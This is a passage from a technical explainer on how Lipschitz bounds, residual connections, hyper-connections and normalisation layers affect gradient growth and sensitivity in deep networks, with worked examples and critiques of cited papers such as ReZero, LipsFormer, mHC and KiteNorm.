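The proportional gap hardly changed in the narrower network and shrank by three quarters in the wider one. For ResNet50, by contrast, the fitted trends imply that from epoch 60 to epoch 90 the lower bound rose by about 20% while the product bound rose about 19-fold. Growth in the product bound is therefore poor evidence that a deep network has become much more sensitive.

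The product bound can even move in the opposite direction to a network's real sensitivity. Khromov and Singh compared networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units. Before training, the product bound rose with depth from two hidden layers onwards, while the lower bound fell steeply. After training, both rose with depth. The effect of depth on sensitivity at initialisation therefore doesn't show what its effect will be after training.

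### Typical stretching at initialisation

Instead of limiting the worst case, signal propagation theory calculates what random weights do to a typical signal. In a wide layer, the squared length of the backward signal changes by an average factor of

χ = n × (variance of the weights) × (average squared slope of the activation function)

Gradients vanish with depth if χ is below 1 and explode if it is above 1. The boundary, χ = 1, is known as the edge of chaos. About half the units in a random ReLU layer are on, so the average squared slope is ½ and a weight variance of 2/n gives χ = 1. Each matrix then has a spectral norm of about 2.8. Over 50 layers, the product bound is about 4 × 10²², yet the average squared length of the signal doesn't change.

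An average of 1 still allows large differences between directions. In the random linear network, the squared singular values average 1, but the largest singular value is 12 and most are close to zero. Dynamical isometry is the stricter condition that all the singular values of the network's Jacobian are near 1, so the network preserves the length of every signal. Yu and Zhang's layers satisfy it exactly because their Jacobians are orthogonal.

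These results describe infinitely wide networks. Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, worked out what happens at finite width in fully connected ReLU networks with independent random weights of the right variance. The average squared entry of the Jacobian doesn't grow or shrink with depth, but the variance of the squared entries is exponential in

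β = 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_{d−1}

where the n's are the widths of the hidden layers. As depth increases, a family of such networks avoids exploding and vanishing gradients, in Hanin's sense, only if this sum stays finite.

The linear case shows why reciprocal widths matter. A Gaussian layer of width n multiplies a vector's squared length by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/n. After N independent layers, the combined factor still has mean 1, but its variance is (1 + 2/n)^N − 1. With 50 layers, that variance is about 0.1 at width 1,000 and about 9,100 at width 10. Both networks satisfy χ = 1, but only the wide one reliably preserves a signal. In the narrow one, a typical draw of the weights shrinks the squared length to about 0.006 of its original value, and rare draws with enormous growth keep the average factor at 1.

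Hanin distinguishes two ways gradients can vary. They can differ greatly from one random initialisation to another, so that no learning rate chosen in advance suits most of them, or among the weights of a single network, so that no single learning rate suits all its weights. For these ReLU networks, β controls both kinds of variation. For a fixed total number of hidden units, equal widths are best because they minimise β. Two layers of 100 units give β = 0.02, while layers of 190 and 10 give about 0.105.

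An earlier experiment by Hanin and Rolnick supports the connection with training. They measured how many passes through a dataset of handwritten digits various networks needed to reach 20% accuracy, averaging over 100 runs for each architecture, and found that β predicted this number well. Hanin's theorems don't cover residual networks, orthogonal initialisation or networks that have already been trained.

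### Jacobians of trained language models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) used 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text to calculate exact Jacobians for every layer of three trained language models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. Each Jacobian describes how a small change in the residual stream, the vector to which every block adds its output, affects the same vector one layer later.

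They tested the alignment condition by comparing the 64 output directions that a layer amplifies most with the 64 input directions that the next layer amplifies most. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the measured overlaps were at or near this level in all three models. Neighbouring layers therefore don't line up broadly, so the product of their norms is probably not close to the network's real sensitivity. But the test could easily miss a single important direction, because one perfectly aligned pair among the 64 would add only about 0.016 to the overlap.

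Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians to follow a disturbance from the first layer to the last. They measured the product's effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of its squared size. In Llama, this was 436 for the last layer alone and about 7 for all 32 layers together. Across all of OLMo's layers, it fell from 326 before training to 42 afterwards, so most of the narrowing came from training. Effective rank doesn't measure growth, however, because doubling every singular value would leave it unchanged. A low rank is therefore compatible with either exploding or vanishing signals.

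A matrix can stretch some vectors by more than its largest eigenvalue only if it is non-normal, meaning that it lacks a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) is an example. In another experiment, Fernando and Guitchounts separated each Jacobian into a part that contains its eigenvalues and a non-normal remainder, and varied only the remainder. Increasing it from zero raised the overall size of the Jacobians' product by several orders of magnitude. An analysis of each layer's eigenvalues would therefore miss much of the amplification through depth in these models.

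The trained models are also far from dynamical isometry. In Llama's first five layers, the largest singular value of a single layer's Jacobian is about a million times the smallest, and in the middle layers it is still a hundred to a thousand times the smallest. The paper's findings about rotation and groups of correlated units mostly concern where signals go and don't show how much a signal grows through the network.

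## How do residual connections change the bound?

A residual connection adds 1 to the upper bound on a layer's Lipschitz constant, but it also gives the backward signal a path around the layer, so the signal can still get through when the layer itself would wipe it out. Over many layers, the extra 1 makes the product bound very large. Most designs that try to control this bound shrink the output that each layer adds to its input.

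### One plus the constant of the branch

Let g(x) = x + f(x), where the branch f has Lipschitz constant K. For any two inputs x and y,

‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + K) ‖x − y‖

The first step is to apply the triangle inequality, by which the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) obtains the result from the more general rule that the Lipschitz constant of a sum of two functions is at most the sum of their Lipschitz constants.

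The bound 1 + K can be loose because a branch may partly cancel its input. If f(x) = −x/2, the bound is 1.5, but the block g(x) = x + f(x) = x/2 has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5. In *LipsFormer*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023) treat 1 + K as the exact constant and conclude that every residual block stretches its input, which this example contradicts.

The triangle inequality also gives a lower limit on the length of the backward signal. The Jacobian of g is I + J, where I is the identity matrix and J is the Jacobian of f, so the block passes the backward signal through unchanged and adds a correction at most K times as long. If K is below 1, at least a fraction 1 − K of the signal's length remains. In a stack of 48 layers that each have constant 0.1, at most 10⁻⁴⁸ of the signal gets through without residual connections. With residual connections, at least 0.6% gets through, and the signal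 can grow at most 97-fold.

If K is 1 or more, the lower limit is zero. For example, the branch f(x) = −x cancels its input completely, so a residual connection alone does not rule out vanishing gradients.

To see where the growth comes from, multiply out the Jacobian of two blocks:

(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁

Each term is one route through the network, which at every block either passes through the branch or skips it. With 48 blocks there are 2⁴⁸ routes. If every branch is 1-Lipschitz, each term has norm at most 1, so the bound is 2⁴⁸, about 3 × 10¹⁴. Without residual connections, the bound for the same 48 blocks is 1. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that reaches the residual bound, in which every branch is the identity function and the signal doubles at every block.

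Trained branches are unlikely to align so perfectly, but even unrelated branches make the signal grow. If each branch is a wide random matrix that preserves the average squared length, its output is nearly perpendicular to its input, and adding the two doubles the squared length. After 48 blocks, a typical signal is 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times longer. Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020) may have seen an effect of this in *ReZero is All You Need*. Adding residual connections to a 32-layer fully connected network without normalisation slowed training, and they suspected this was because the signal's variance depends on depth.

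### Average growth per layer

A Lyapunov exponent is a signal's average logarithmic growth per layer as the depth goes to infinity. If the signal has length s after N layers, the exponent is the limit of (log s)/N. A network that enlarges a signal by 10% at every layer has exponent log 1.1, or about 0.095. The signal explodes if the exponent is positive and vanishes if it is negative, and a single network can have different exponents for different directions.

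Borkar (2026), in *Exploding and vanishing gradients in deep neural networks*, uses Lyapunov exponents to argue that residual connections stabilise deep networks in general. The model is stylised, as Borkar acknowledges. Its layers are smooth, which excludes ReLU, and are drawn independently from one distribution. Their Jacobians are invertible, and the activations converge to a fixed point as depth increases. The Jacobians then behave like independent random matrices A. A theorem by Furstenberg and Kifer gives each exponent as an average of log ‖Au‖ over random matrices A and unit vectors u, where the direction of Au has the same distribution as the direction of u.

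According to the paper's main theorem, a residual connection brings the exponents closer to those of the identity map. The proof relies on the claim that the average of log ‖u + Au‖ is smaller than the average of log ‖Au‖ because the direction of u + Au lies between the directions of u and Au. This does not follow, because exponents depend on lengths as well as directions. If A is the identity, the exponent is 0 without the residual connection and log 2, about 0.69, with it. The proof also uses the same distribution of directions for A and for I + A, although the correct distributions for the two matrices generally differ.

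If A multiplies every vector by a positive number a, the residual connection changes the exponent from log a to log(1 + a), which is closer to zero only if a is below about 0.62. At a = 0.1, for example, the exponent changes from −2.3 to 0.095. Residual connections therefore stabilise a deep network reliably only if its branches' outputs are small relative to their inputs.

### Scaling the branches

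Suppose we multiply each of 48 1-Lipschitz branches by 1/48. The bound falls from 3 × 10¹⁴ to

(1 + 1/48)⁴⁸ ≈ 2.69

and as the depth N grows, with a scale of 1/N, it approaches e, about 2.72. Long routes now contribute very little. The routes through exactly k branches together add at most about 1/k!, and these terms sum to e. At least (1 − 1/48)⁴⁸, or 36%, of the signal survives, so the largest singular value of the whole Jacobian is at most 7.4 times the smallest. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) expects suitably scaled residual networks to train quickly for this reason.

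ReZero multiplies each residual branch f(x) by a learned number α that starts at zero, so each block computes x + αf(x). The stack of blocks therefore begins as the identity function, and every singular value of its Jacobian is initially 1, whatever the branches contain. The weights inside the branches receive no gradient at the first step, because their gradient is multiplied by α, which is still zero. They begin to change once α has moved away from zero.

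Bachlechner and colleagues illustrate the benefit with L single-unit layers that share one weight w, so the output is (1 + αw)ᴸx. The derivative with respect to w is Lα(1 + αw)ᴸ⁻¹x. For 48 layers with α, w and x all equal to 1, this is about 7 × 10¹⁵, but it is zero if w is changed to −1. If α starts at zero, the derivative with respect to α is only Lwx, which is 48 when w and x are 1.

In their language-modelling experiments, a 64-layer transformer diverged when the scales started at 1 but trained when they started at 0. With 12 layers both versions trained, but the one that started at 0 reached a set loss in 8,800 steps, compared with 14,506. When the 12-layer model started at 1, training pushed the scales down for about the first 50 steps. In the models that started at 0, the average size of α ended at 0.0898 with 12 layers and 0.0185 with 64. These values are close to 1/12 and 1/64, so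 gradient descent arrived at roughly the scaling that the bound suggests.

However, ReZero guarantees nothing after the first update, because the scales and the weights inside the branches can both grow. One image classifier diverged easily unless the scales had their own small, constant learning rate.

LipsFormer, a transformer for images, multiplies the output of each residual branch by learned scales, one per feature, that start small and positive. If N branches each have a Lipschitz constant of at most κ and every scale is 1/N, the network's constant is at most (1 + κ/N)ᴺ, which is below e^κ at any depth. To keep κ small at the start, LipsFormer divides each weight matrix in its convolution and feed-forward layers by the matrix's spectral norm, and replaces standard attention and layer normalisation with versions that have finite constants. Qi and colleagues trained it without the usual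 warm-up, in which the learning rate is raised gradually at the start.

The bound e^κ is useful only if κ is small, but the paper's limit for its attention block is large. For T tokens, one term of that limit is 2T(T − 1)τ times a weight norm and other factors, where τ multiplies the attention logits. The experiments set τ to 12. With 49 tokens and the remaining factors equal to 1, this term alone is about 56,000, and a bound of e⁵⁶⁰⁰⁰ is too large to be useful in practice. Newhouse and colleagues add that the published code may remove even this guarantee, because it sets to zero a small constant that prevents division by zero in the attention block.

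The LipsFormer experiments support keeping the scales small, but not the exact value in the theorem. The paper's list of settings gives a scale of 1/N, while its main text suggests 0.1 or 0.2. In a 25-block model, initial scales of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gave accuracies of 81.4%, 81.6% and 81.3%, and training diverged at 0.4. If we count a single 1-Lipschitz branch per block, the bound is about 700 at a scale of 0.3 and 4,500 at 0.4. Replacing the spectral initialisation with a standard one left the accuracy at 81.6%, so training did not depend on starting with 1-Lipschitz matrices. The scales grew early in training and then levelled off. The paper mentions the option of restricting them to a fixed range, but the method does not constrain the weight matrices after initialisation.

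Neither design can keep a residual block strictly 1-Lipschitz through the bound 1 + K, since K would have to be 0, making the branch's output constant. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) considers averaging the two paths to get ½x + ½f(x). This is 1-Lipschitz whenever f is, but after 48 blocks the direct path scales the input by 2⁻⁴⁸. The paper drops residual connections because its layers already preserve the gradient's length.

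*Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (2024) uses a more lopsided average:

(1 − 1/N)x + (1/N)f(x)

The block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + (K − 1)/N. If every branch is 1-Lipschitz, the network is too, at any depth. The direct path still carries 36% of the signal when N is 48. The table compares the designs for 48 branches with constant K.

| Block | Most growth, K = 1 | Most growth, K = 10 | Least signal left, K = 1 |
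|---|---|---|---|
| x + f(x) | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁵⁰ | 0 |
| ReZero, before the first update | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x + f(x)/48 | 2.69 | 8,800 | 0.36 |
| ½x + ½f(x) | 1 | 3 × 10³⁵ | 0 |
| (47/48)x + f(x)/48 | 1 | 3,800 | 0.13 |

The column for K = 10 shows that a fixed scale is not enough once the weights grow. Newhouse and colleagues combined the lopsided average with a cap on the norm of every weight matrix, which they enforced after each training step. Of these methods, only this one has a guarantee that lasts throughout training. With a cap of 1, the 1-Lipschitz property holds for attention too, provided that activations also have norm at most 1. But to match the accuracy of an ordinary transformer, they had to raise the cap to 16. A feed-forward branch with two such matrices can have a constant of more than 200, which is why the transformer mentioned earlier had a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The architecture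 had no normalisation layers, so without a cap its main protection was the scaling of its branches, and training diverged.

### Learned mixing in place of the identity

All these designs keep a fixed direct path. Hyper-connections, a design from 2024, make that path learnable. They replace the single vector that passes from layer to layer with n parallel streams, often four, and each layer computes

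X′ = H_res X + H_postᵀ f(H_pre X)

where each row of X is one stream. H_pre combines the streams into one input for the branch f, H_post distributes the branch's output among the streams, and H_res is an n × n matrix that mixes the streams directly.

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *mHC*, a DeepSeek paper, that learning H_res alone accounted for 0.022 of the total 0.027 reduction in loss. Fixing H_res as the identity would therefore give up most of the benefit. But when H_res is learned, the direct path through many layers is a product of learned matrices, and nothing keeps this product near the identity.

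Their solution requires H_res to be doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and every row and every column sums to one. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones. The square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares, so for any vector x,

‖Hx‖² = Σᵢ(Σⱼ Hᵢⱼxⱼ)² ≤ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼxⱼ² = Σⱼ xⱼ² = ‖x‖²

The inequality uses the row sums, and the next step uses the column sums. The spectral norm of H is therefore at most 1, and it equals 1 because H leaves a vector of ones unchanged. Row sums alone would not give this bound, because a 4 × 4 matrix that copies the first stream into all four has rows that sum to one but a norm of 2.

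The product of two doubly stochastic matrices G and H is also doubly stochastic. Its entries are non-negative, and since G and H each leave the vector of ones unchanged, GH does too, so its rows sum to one. The same argument applied to the transposes shows that its columns also sum to one. The norm of the direct path therefore stays at 1 for any number of layers.

Xie and colleagues tested this on language models with 27 billion parameters. They measured amplification of the forward signal by the largest sum of absolute values along any row of the product, and of the backward signal by the largest such sum along any column. The maximum was about 3,000 without the constraint and about 1.6 with it. Near step 12,000, the unconstrained model's loss surged and its gradient norm was unstable. The constrained model's gradient norm was as steady as an ordinary residual network's, and it finished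 with a loss 0.021 lower.

The timing fits the theory, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mixing matrices, because the constrained version also makes H_pre and H_post non-negative. Despite the surge, the unconstrained model beat the ordinary residual network on all eight benchmarks, though the constrained model beat the unconstrained one on seven.

The maximum was 1.6 rather than 1 because the method only approximates the constraint. It makes every entry positive, then rescales the columns and the rows in turn, 20 times. Wang and Qiu (2026) warn in *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* that this can converge too slowly and leave the norm uncontrolled. For example, if a matrix has rows (1, 1) and (δ, 1), where δ is positive but negligible, then after 20 rounds its rows sum to one, but its columns sum to 0.976 and 1.024. In the product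 of 48 copies of this rescaled matrix, the larger column sum is 1.69.

Such errors are bounded, however. If the rows of every matrix sum to exactly one, so do the rows of their product. With four streams, no column of the product can then sum to more than 4, so its spectral norm cannot exceed 2. Wang and Qiu replace the repeated rescaling with Newton's method, which solves the 4 × 4 problem more accurately and, for large batches, more than 20 times faster.

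Even an exactly doubly stochastic mixing matrix can make part of the signal vanish. For example, replacing each of the four streams with their average erases the differences between them. *cmHC* (2026) reports that learned mixing matrices tend to stay close to their initial values, which only pass the streams through unchanged or reorder them. To force more mixing, its method blends the matrices with the uniform averaging matrix. It does this only in the early layers, because a 4% blend at each of 48 layers would leave at most 14% of the differences between streams on the direct path.

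The constraint also doesn't apply to the branches. In DeepSeek's version, the entries of H_post can be as large as 2 and those of H_pre as large as 1, so with four streams their norms can reach 4 and 2. If we hold the mixing coefficients fixed, each layer's constant is at most 1 + 8K. The coefficients depend on the input, which adds further terms to this bound.

This gap mattered in Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026), a language model with 314 billion parameters and 53 layers. Its developers found that entries of H_post above 1 repeatedly amplified the branches' outputs, and that very large activations built up with depth. They started training with the original range of 0 to 2 and gradually lowered the upper limit to 1. That reduces the bound for each layer to 1 + 4K, but the product of these bounds still grows exponentially with depth unless something also limits the branches.

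## Does normalisation lower a network's sensitivity or raise it?

Normalisation can either lower or raise a network's sensitivity. A normalisation layer divides its input by the input's spread, so it shrinks small changes when the spread is large and magnifies them when the spread is small. Papers that reach opposite conclusions have mostly studied different inputs or different stages of training.

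### The Jacobian of layer normalisation

Layer normalisation takes a vector z with d entries, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

z̃ = (z − μ**1**) / σ

where **1** is a vector of ones. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Suppose z changes by a small vector v. The mean changes by **1**ᵀv/d and the standard deviation by z̃ᵀv/d, so z̃ changes by

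(1/σ) (v − **1**(**1**ᵀv)/d − z̃(z̃ᵀv)/d)

The vectors **1** and z̃ are perpendicular and each has squared length d, so the two subtracted terms are the components of v along **1** and z̃. Layer normalisation removes these components because its output doesn't change when we add a constant to every entry or rescale the whole vector. It divides the rest of v by σ. Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KiteNorm* that the spectral norm of the Jacobian is at most the largest gain divided by σ. If all the gains are equal and d is at least 3, the norm is exactly gain/σ.

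To avoid dividing by zero, implementations replace σ with √(σ² + ε), where ε is a small constant, often 10⁻⁵. In *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, Than (2025) gives the corresponding bound as 1/√(σ² + ε) for a gain of 1.

| Spread of the input, σ | Largest magnification |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0 (all entries equal) | 316 |

The last value is also the layer's global Lipschitz constant. Without ε, the layer would have no finite Lipschitz constant, because the factor would grow without limit as the entries approached one another.

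Small spreads occur in practice. Trochelmann and colleagues initialise their token embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so a normalisation layer applied directly to these vectors magnifies changes about 50-fold.

### Inside the branch or on the main path

The original transformer normalised after each residual addition, computing LN(x + f(x)), where LN is layer normalisation. This arrangement is called post-norm. Most large transformers now use pre-norm, x + f(LN(x)), which normalises only the input to the branch. If N is the Jacobian of the normalisation layer and J that of the branch, the two designs compare as follows:

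| Design | Jacobian of one block | Effect of a large σ | Effect of a small σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | N(I + J) | damps every route | magnifies every route |
| Pre-norm | I + JN | damps the branch only | magnifies the branch only |

Pre-norm greatly reduces the 17-million-fold growth that 48 random residual branches cause without normalisation. Suppose each branch normalises its input, and the residual stream starts with spread 1 and gains an unrelated vector of spread 1 at every block. When the stream reaches block k, its squared spread is k. The branch then adds only 1/k of the signal's squared length, so the block multiplies that squared length by 1 + 1/k. Over 48 blocks these factors multiply to 49, so the signal becomes seven times longer.

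The drawback is that later branches influence the growing stream less and less. Trochelmann and colleagues list poorly used deep layers among the weaknesses of pre-norm, which is one reason they return to post-norm.

In post-norm, the backward signal passes through every normalisation layer. If a branch has Lipschitz constant K, one block multiplies the signal by at most (gain/σ)(1 + K), so the signal shrinks whenever σ exceeds gain × (1 + K). For example, suppose the gain is 1, x has spread 1, and the branch adds an unrelated vector of spread 3 that hardly depends on x. The sum has spread √10, so the block passes back about 32% of the signal. After ten such blocks, about 0.001% is left. A branch that passes back more gradient can offset this loss.

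Trochelmann and colleagues observed such an increase in spread when they trained a 12-layer post-norm transformer at a high learning rate. Early in training, σ rose sharply while the vectors for different tokens turned towards the same direction (rank collapse), and the run diverged. Multiplying the branches by a small enough constant reversed both trends. The timing does not show whether the growing spread caused the collapse or resulted from it.

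Their method, KiteNorm, multiplies each branch by 1/(2L) in a transformer of L layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. It also adds a penalty to the loss whenever σ² exceeds 1, places a second normalisation layer inside each branch, and gives every normalisation layer a single gain instead of one per feature. In a 48-layer comparison, KiteNorm reached a perplexity (a measure of next-token prediction error, where lower is better) of 19.1, compared with 20.2 for pre-norm and 24.8 for ordinary post-norm. With 1.3 billion parameters, pre-norm diverged at the highest learning rate tested, while KiteNorm trained at every rate.

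Two further tests support the role of σ. Without the penalty, a 96-layer version of KiteNorm diverged late in training at a high learning rate. Adding the same penalty to a 12-layer pre-norm transformer made it less stable. The Jacobians suggest that the results differ because a large σ in pre-norm damps the branches without blocking the main path. However, the tests do not isolate the gradient as the cause, because limiting σ also changes the forward signal. Trochelmann and colleagues acknowledge that the bound gives no general guarantee against vanishing gradients.

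Some transformers also normalise the queries and keys inside attention, which limits the size of the attention logits.

### Evidence for a smoother loss

Batch normalisation has the same Jacobian as layer normalisation, except that it acts on one feature across the m examples in a batch. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, use this to compare a network before and after the insertion of a single batch normalisation layer. Let g be the gradient that arrives from the layers above, with one entry per example, and let ŷ be the normalised feature. If g is the same in both networks, the squared length of the gradient that leaves the new layer is at most

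(gain²/σ²) (‖g‖² − (**1**ᵀg)²/m − (ŷᵀg)²/m)

The bracket is never larger than ‖g‖², so the layer shrinks the gradient whenever σ is at least as large as the gain. Santurkar and colleagues report that σ tends to be large in practice. If σ is smaller than the gain, the gradient can grow.

Their experiments used VGG, a convolutional image classifier without residual connections, on the CIFAR-10 images. At various points in training, they moved the weights along the gradient and recorded how much the loss and the gradient changed. With batch normalisation, the loss varied over a much narrower range, and early in training the change in the gradient was nearly 100 times smaller. A gradient that changes slowly stays accurate over a longer step, so the network can train at a higher learning rate.

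Santurkar and colleagues also tested the older explanation that batch normalisation works by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs steady. After every normalisation layer, they added random noise whose mean and variance changed at each step. The inputs became less steady than in a network without normalisation, but training was almost as good as with ordinary batch normalisation. Dividing activations by other measures of their size, such as the average absolute value, also smoothed the loss and gave comparable training. These results suggest that the rescaling is the useful part. However, they measured the loss only near the weights that training visited, and their theorem covers the addition of only one normalisation layer.

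Than's theorem extends the argument to many layers by multiplying the product bound by the Lipschitz constant of every normalisation layer. If each of these layers divides by a large σ, the bound falls exponentially with the number of layers. In a ResNet18 with 20 batch normalisation layers, the product of the factors 1/σ was about 10⁻²⁵ after training. The product of the weight norms was about 10⁵⁰, which leaves a bound of roughly 10²⁵ if we ignore the residual connections.

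Part of this factor of 10⁻²⁵ may only undo growth in the weights that had no effect on the output, because normalisation cancels the scale of the weights. If we multiply a weight matrix by 10, the following σ also becomes ten times larger and, ignoring ε, the network computes the same function. The product of weight norms rises tenfold, and the normalisation factor falls to a tenth of its value.

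The theorem also shows only that normalisation lowers an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, not necessarily the constant itself. For batch normalisation, it treats the mean and variance as fixed, which is correct for a trained network in use but not during training, when they depend on the batch. Than gives the Lipschitz constant of a batch normalisation layer as the Euclidean length of the vector of 1/σ values, but the correct value is the largest entry. For 512 features with standard deviation 1, Than's formula gives about 23 instead of 1.

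For layer normalisation, the theorem uses the smallest spread over all inputs. That spread can be zero, and 20 layers then multiply the bound by 316²⁰, or about 10⁵⁰. The exponential reduction applies only to inputs whose activations have a large spread at every layer, so it concerns a local Lipschitz constant.

### Gradients relative to activations

Since normalisation changes the scale of activations, the absolute size of a Jacobian can be misleading. If each of 50 layers doubles its input, the Jacobian has norm 2⁵⁰, but a 1% change in the input still changes the output by 1%. Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017), in *The exploding gradient problem demystified*, therefore measure relative sensitivity. Their gradient scale coefficient is

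(typical stretch of the Jacobian) × ‖input‖ / ‖output‖

where the typical stretch is the root-mean-square change in length of a unit vector with random direction. They prove that rescaling the network without changing its predictions leaves the coefficient unchanged. In their definition, gradients explode when this number grows exponentially with depth.

For layer normalisation with a gain of 1, ignoring ε, the coefficient works out as

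√(1 − 2/d) × √(1 + μ²/σ²)

In a wide layer whose entries average zero, this coefficient is close to 1 whatever the value of σ. Normalisation scales the activations and any changes to them by the same factor, so the damping in Than's theorem mostly disappears on this measure. The coefficient rises when the mean of the entries is large relative to σ, because the layer removes the mean and rescales what remains. It is about 3.2 when the mean is three times σ.

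Philipp and colleagues tested randomly initialised fully connected networks on Gaussian noise. They found exploding gradients in several popular designs, including some with normalisation, even though the activations stayed bounded. They conclude that normalisation can make the explosion worse. Residual networks had much smaller gradients.

### Batch normalisation at initialisation

Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, calculated how fast gradients grow in infinitely wide, fully connected networks with random weights, batch normalisation and no residual connections. For ReLU and large batches, the squared length of the gradient grows by a factor of

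π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.467

at every layer. We can recover this number in three steps:

1. A normalised feature has mean 0 and variance 1 across the batch. About half its values are negative, so ReLU halves the squared length of the backward signal.
2. After ReLU, the average squared value is 1/2, but the mean is 1/√(2π), so the variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.34. With weights of variance 1/n in a layer n units wide, each feature of the next layer has this same variance across the batch.
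3. Batch normalisation divides the squared signal by that variance, and 0.5/0.34 is about 1.467.

The growth occurs because ReLU gives all the examples a common positive component, and batch normalisation removes it by subtracting the mean across examples, then enlarges the differences that remain. Layer normalisation instead subtracts the mean across features, which is close to zero with random weights, so it divides by the full 0.5 and the factor is 1. Yang and colleagues' result therefore does not apply to transformers with layer normalisation.

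If the gradient's squared length grows by a factor of 1.467 at each layer, the gradient becomes about 14,000 times longer over 50 layers. Changing the initial scale of the weights doesn't help, because normalisation cancels it. Yang and colleagues prove that gradients explode with any activation function that isn't constant, provided that all the examples in a batch settle into the same statistical relation to one another. In their simulations, the examples did so with common activation functions. The growth is slowest without any activation function, when the squared length grows by a factor of (B − 2)/(B − 3) per layer for batches of B examples. The gradient then grows about 1.5-fold over 50 layers with B = 64, but its squared length doubles at every layer with B = 4. A larger ε reduces the explosion but does not eliminate it.

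In one demonstration, two batches of 64 points that differed in a single point went through a deep network with batch normalisation and no activation functions. Batch normalisation makes each point's output depend on the whole batch, and the difference grew until the two sets of outputs were almost uncorrelated.

The explosion may not last. Yang and colleagues found that the gradients in different layers became far more similar in size after a single training step, provided the initial gradients had not caused numerical problems. This may be because normalisation cancels the scale of the weights. When the length of a weight matrix doesn't affect the loss, the gradient is perpendicular to the matrix, so a step always lengthens it. Doubling the length also halves the gradient, because it doubles the σ that normalisation divides by. Suppose a matrix has length 1 and gradient length G, and the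 learning rate η is large enough that ηG is much larger than 1. After one step, the matrix has a length of about ηG. If its new direction is about as sensitive as the old one, its gradient falls to about G/(ηG) = 1/η, whatever G was.

This helps reconcile the explosion with the smoother loss that Santurkar and colleagues measured during training. Depth also matters, since a factor of 1.467 lengthens the gradient less than sevenfold over ten layers.

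### Exponential growth with orthogonal weights

Soleymani and colleagues show that normalisation can also produce extreme sensitivity even when no weight matrix stretches its input. They arrange a batch as a matrix X with one row per example and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies X by a weight matrix W and divides every column by its length. They first leave out activation functions and the subtraction of the mean. They prove that, for any depth, there are orthogonal weight matrices for which the input Lipschitz constant is at least exponential in the depth.

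An example with two features shows the mechanism. Let the columns u and v be nearly parallel vectors of length 1, with inner product 1 − δ. A rotation by 45° replaces them with (u + v)/√2 and (v − u)/√2, whose lengths are √(2 − δ) and √δ. Normalisation then scales both columns to length 1, which magnifies the second column, the scaled difference between u and v, by 1/√δ. This is a 10,000-fold increase if δ is 10⁻⁸. If u and v were exactly parallel, the second column would be zero, and normalisation could not magnify it.

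The general proof follows two inputs through the network:

1. Choose a square matrix X₀ whose columns have length 1 and inner products 1 − δ. Its smallest singular value is √δ.
2. Set one of the smallest singular values to zero to get a second matrix Y₀, which is only √δ away. Y₀ lacks full rank, meaning that one of its columns is a combination of the others.
3. At each layer, choose a rotation that brings the columns of X closer to perpendicular. An inequality from *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (2023) guarantees that one exists. After all the layers, the smallest singular value of X is above a fixed constant.
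4. No layer can raise the rank of Y, and a matrix without full rank is always at least as far from X as the smallest singular value of X. The two outputs therefore differ by at least that constant.
5. Choose δ exponentially small in the depth. The distance between the outputs divided by the distance between the inputs is then exponentially large.

The parameter Lipschitz constant explodes by the same argument. Soleymani and colleagues fix the input as the identity matrix and use scaled copies of X₀ and Y₀ as two choices of the first-layer weights. All the weight matrices have norm at most 1, but the first is no longer orthogonal. They extend both results to normalisation with mean subtraction and to ReLU. For ReLU, they add 2 to every normalised value so that ReLU leaves them all unchanged.

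The proof omits ε, so depth matters less than the theorem suggests. In the two-feature example, δ can be arbitrarily small, so even a single layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. With ε = 10⁻⁵ in the standard form of batch normalisation, one layer can magnify a change at most 316-fold, but the magnification can still grow with depth. Suppose every weight matrix is the identity and one feature has the same value for every example in the batch. Each layer then multiplies a small enough disturbance to that feature by 316, so 50 layers multiply it by 10¹²⁵.

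Some guarantees for optimising nonsmooth functions bound the number of training steps needed by a power of the Lipschitz constant, with no explicit dependence on the number of weights. Soleymani and colleagues conclude that in normalised networks, such a bound can still be exponential in the number of weights. This weakens the guarantees, but it doesn't show that training a normalised network takes exponentially many steps.

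### Worst cases and ordinary inputs

The identity network can be extremely sensitive at one input and stable at another. If every feature has spread 1 across the batch, the 50 layers together magnify a small change by a factor of about 1. If a feature is constant across the batch, the factor is 10¹²⁵, but only for disturbances smaller than about 10⁻¹²⁵. A larger disturbance stops growing once the feature's spread is near 1. The smallest positive number that the standard 32-bit floating-point format can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so it cannot represent a disturbance small enough to grow by the full factor.

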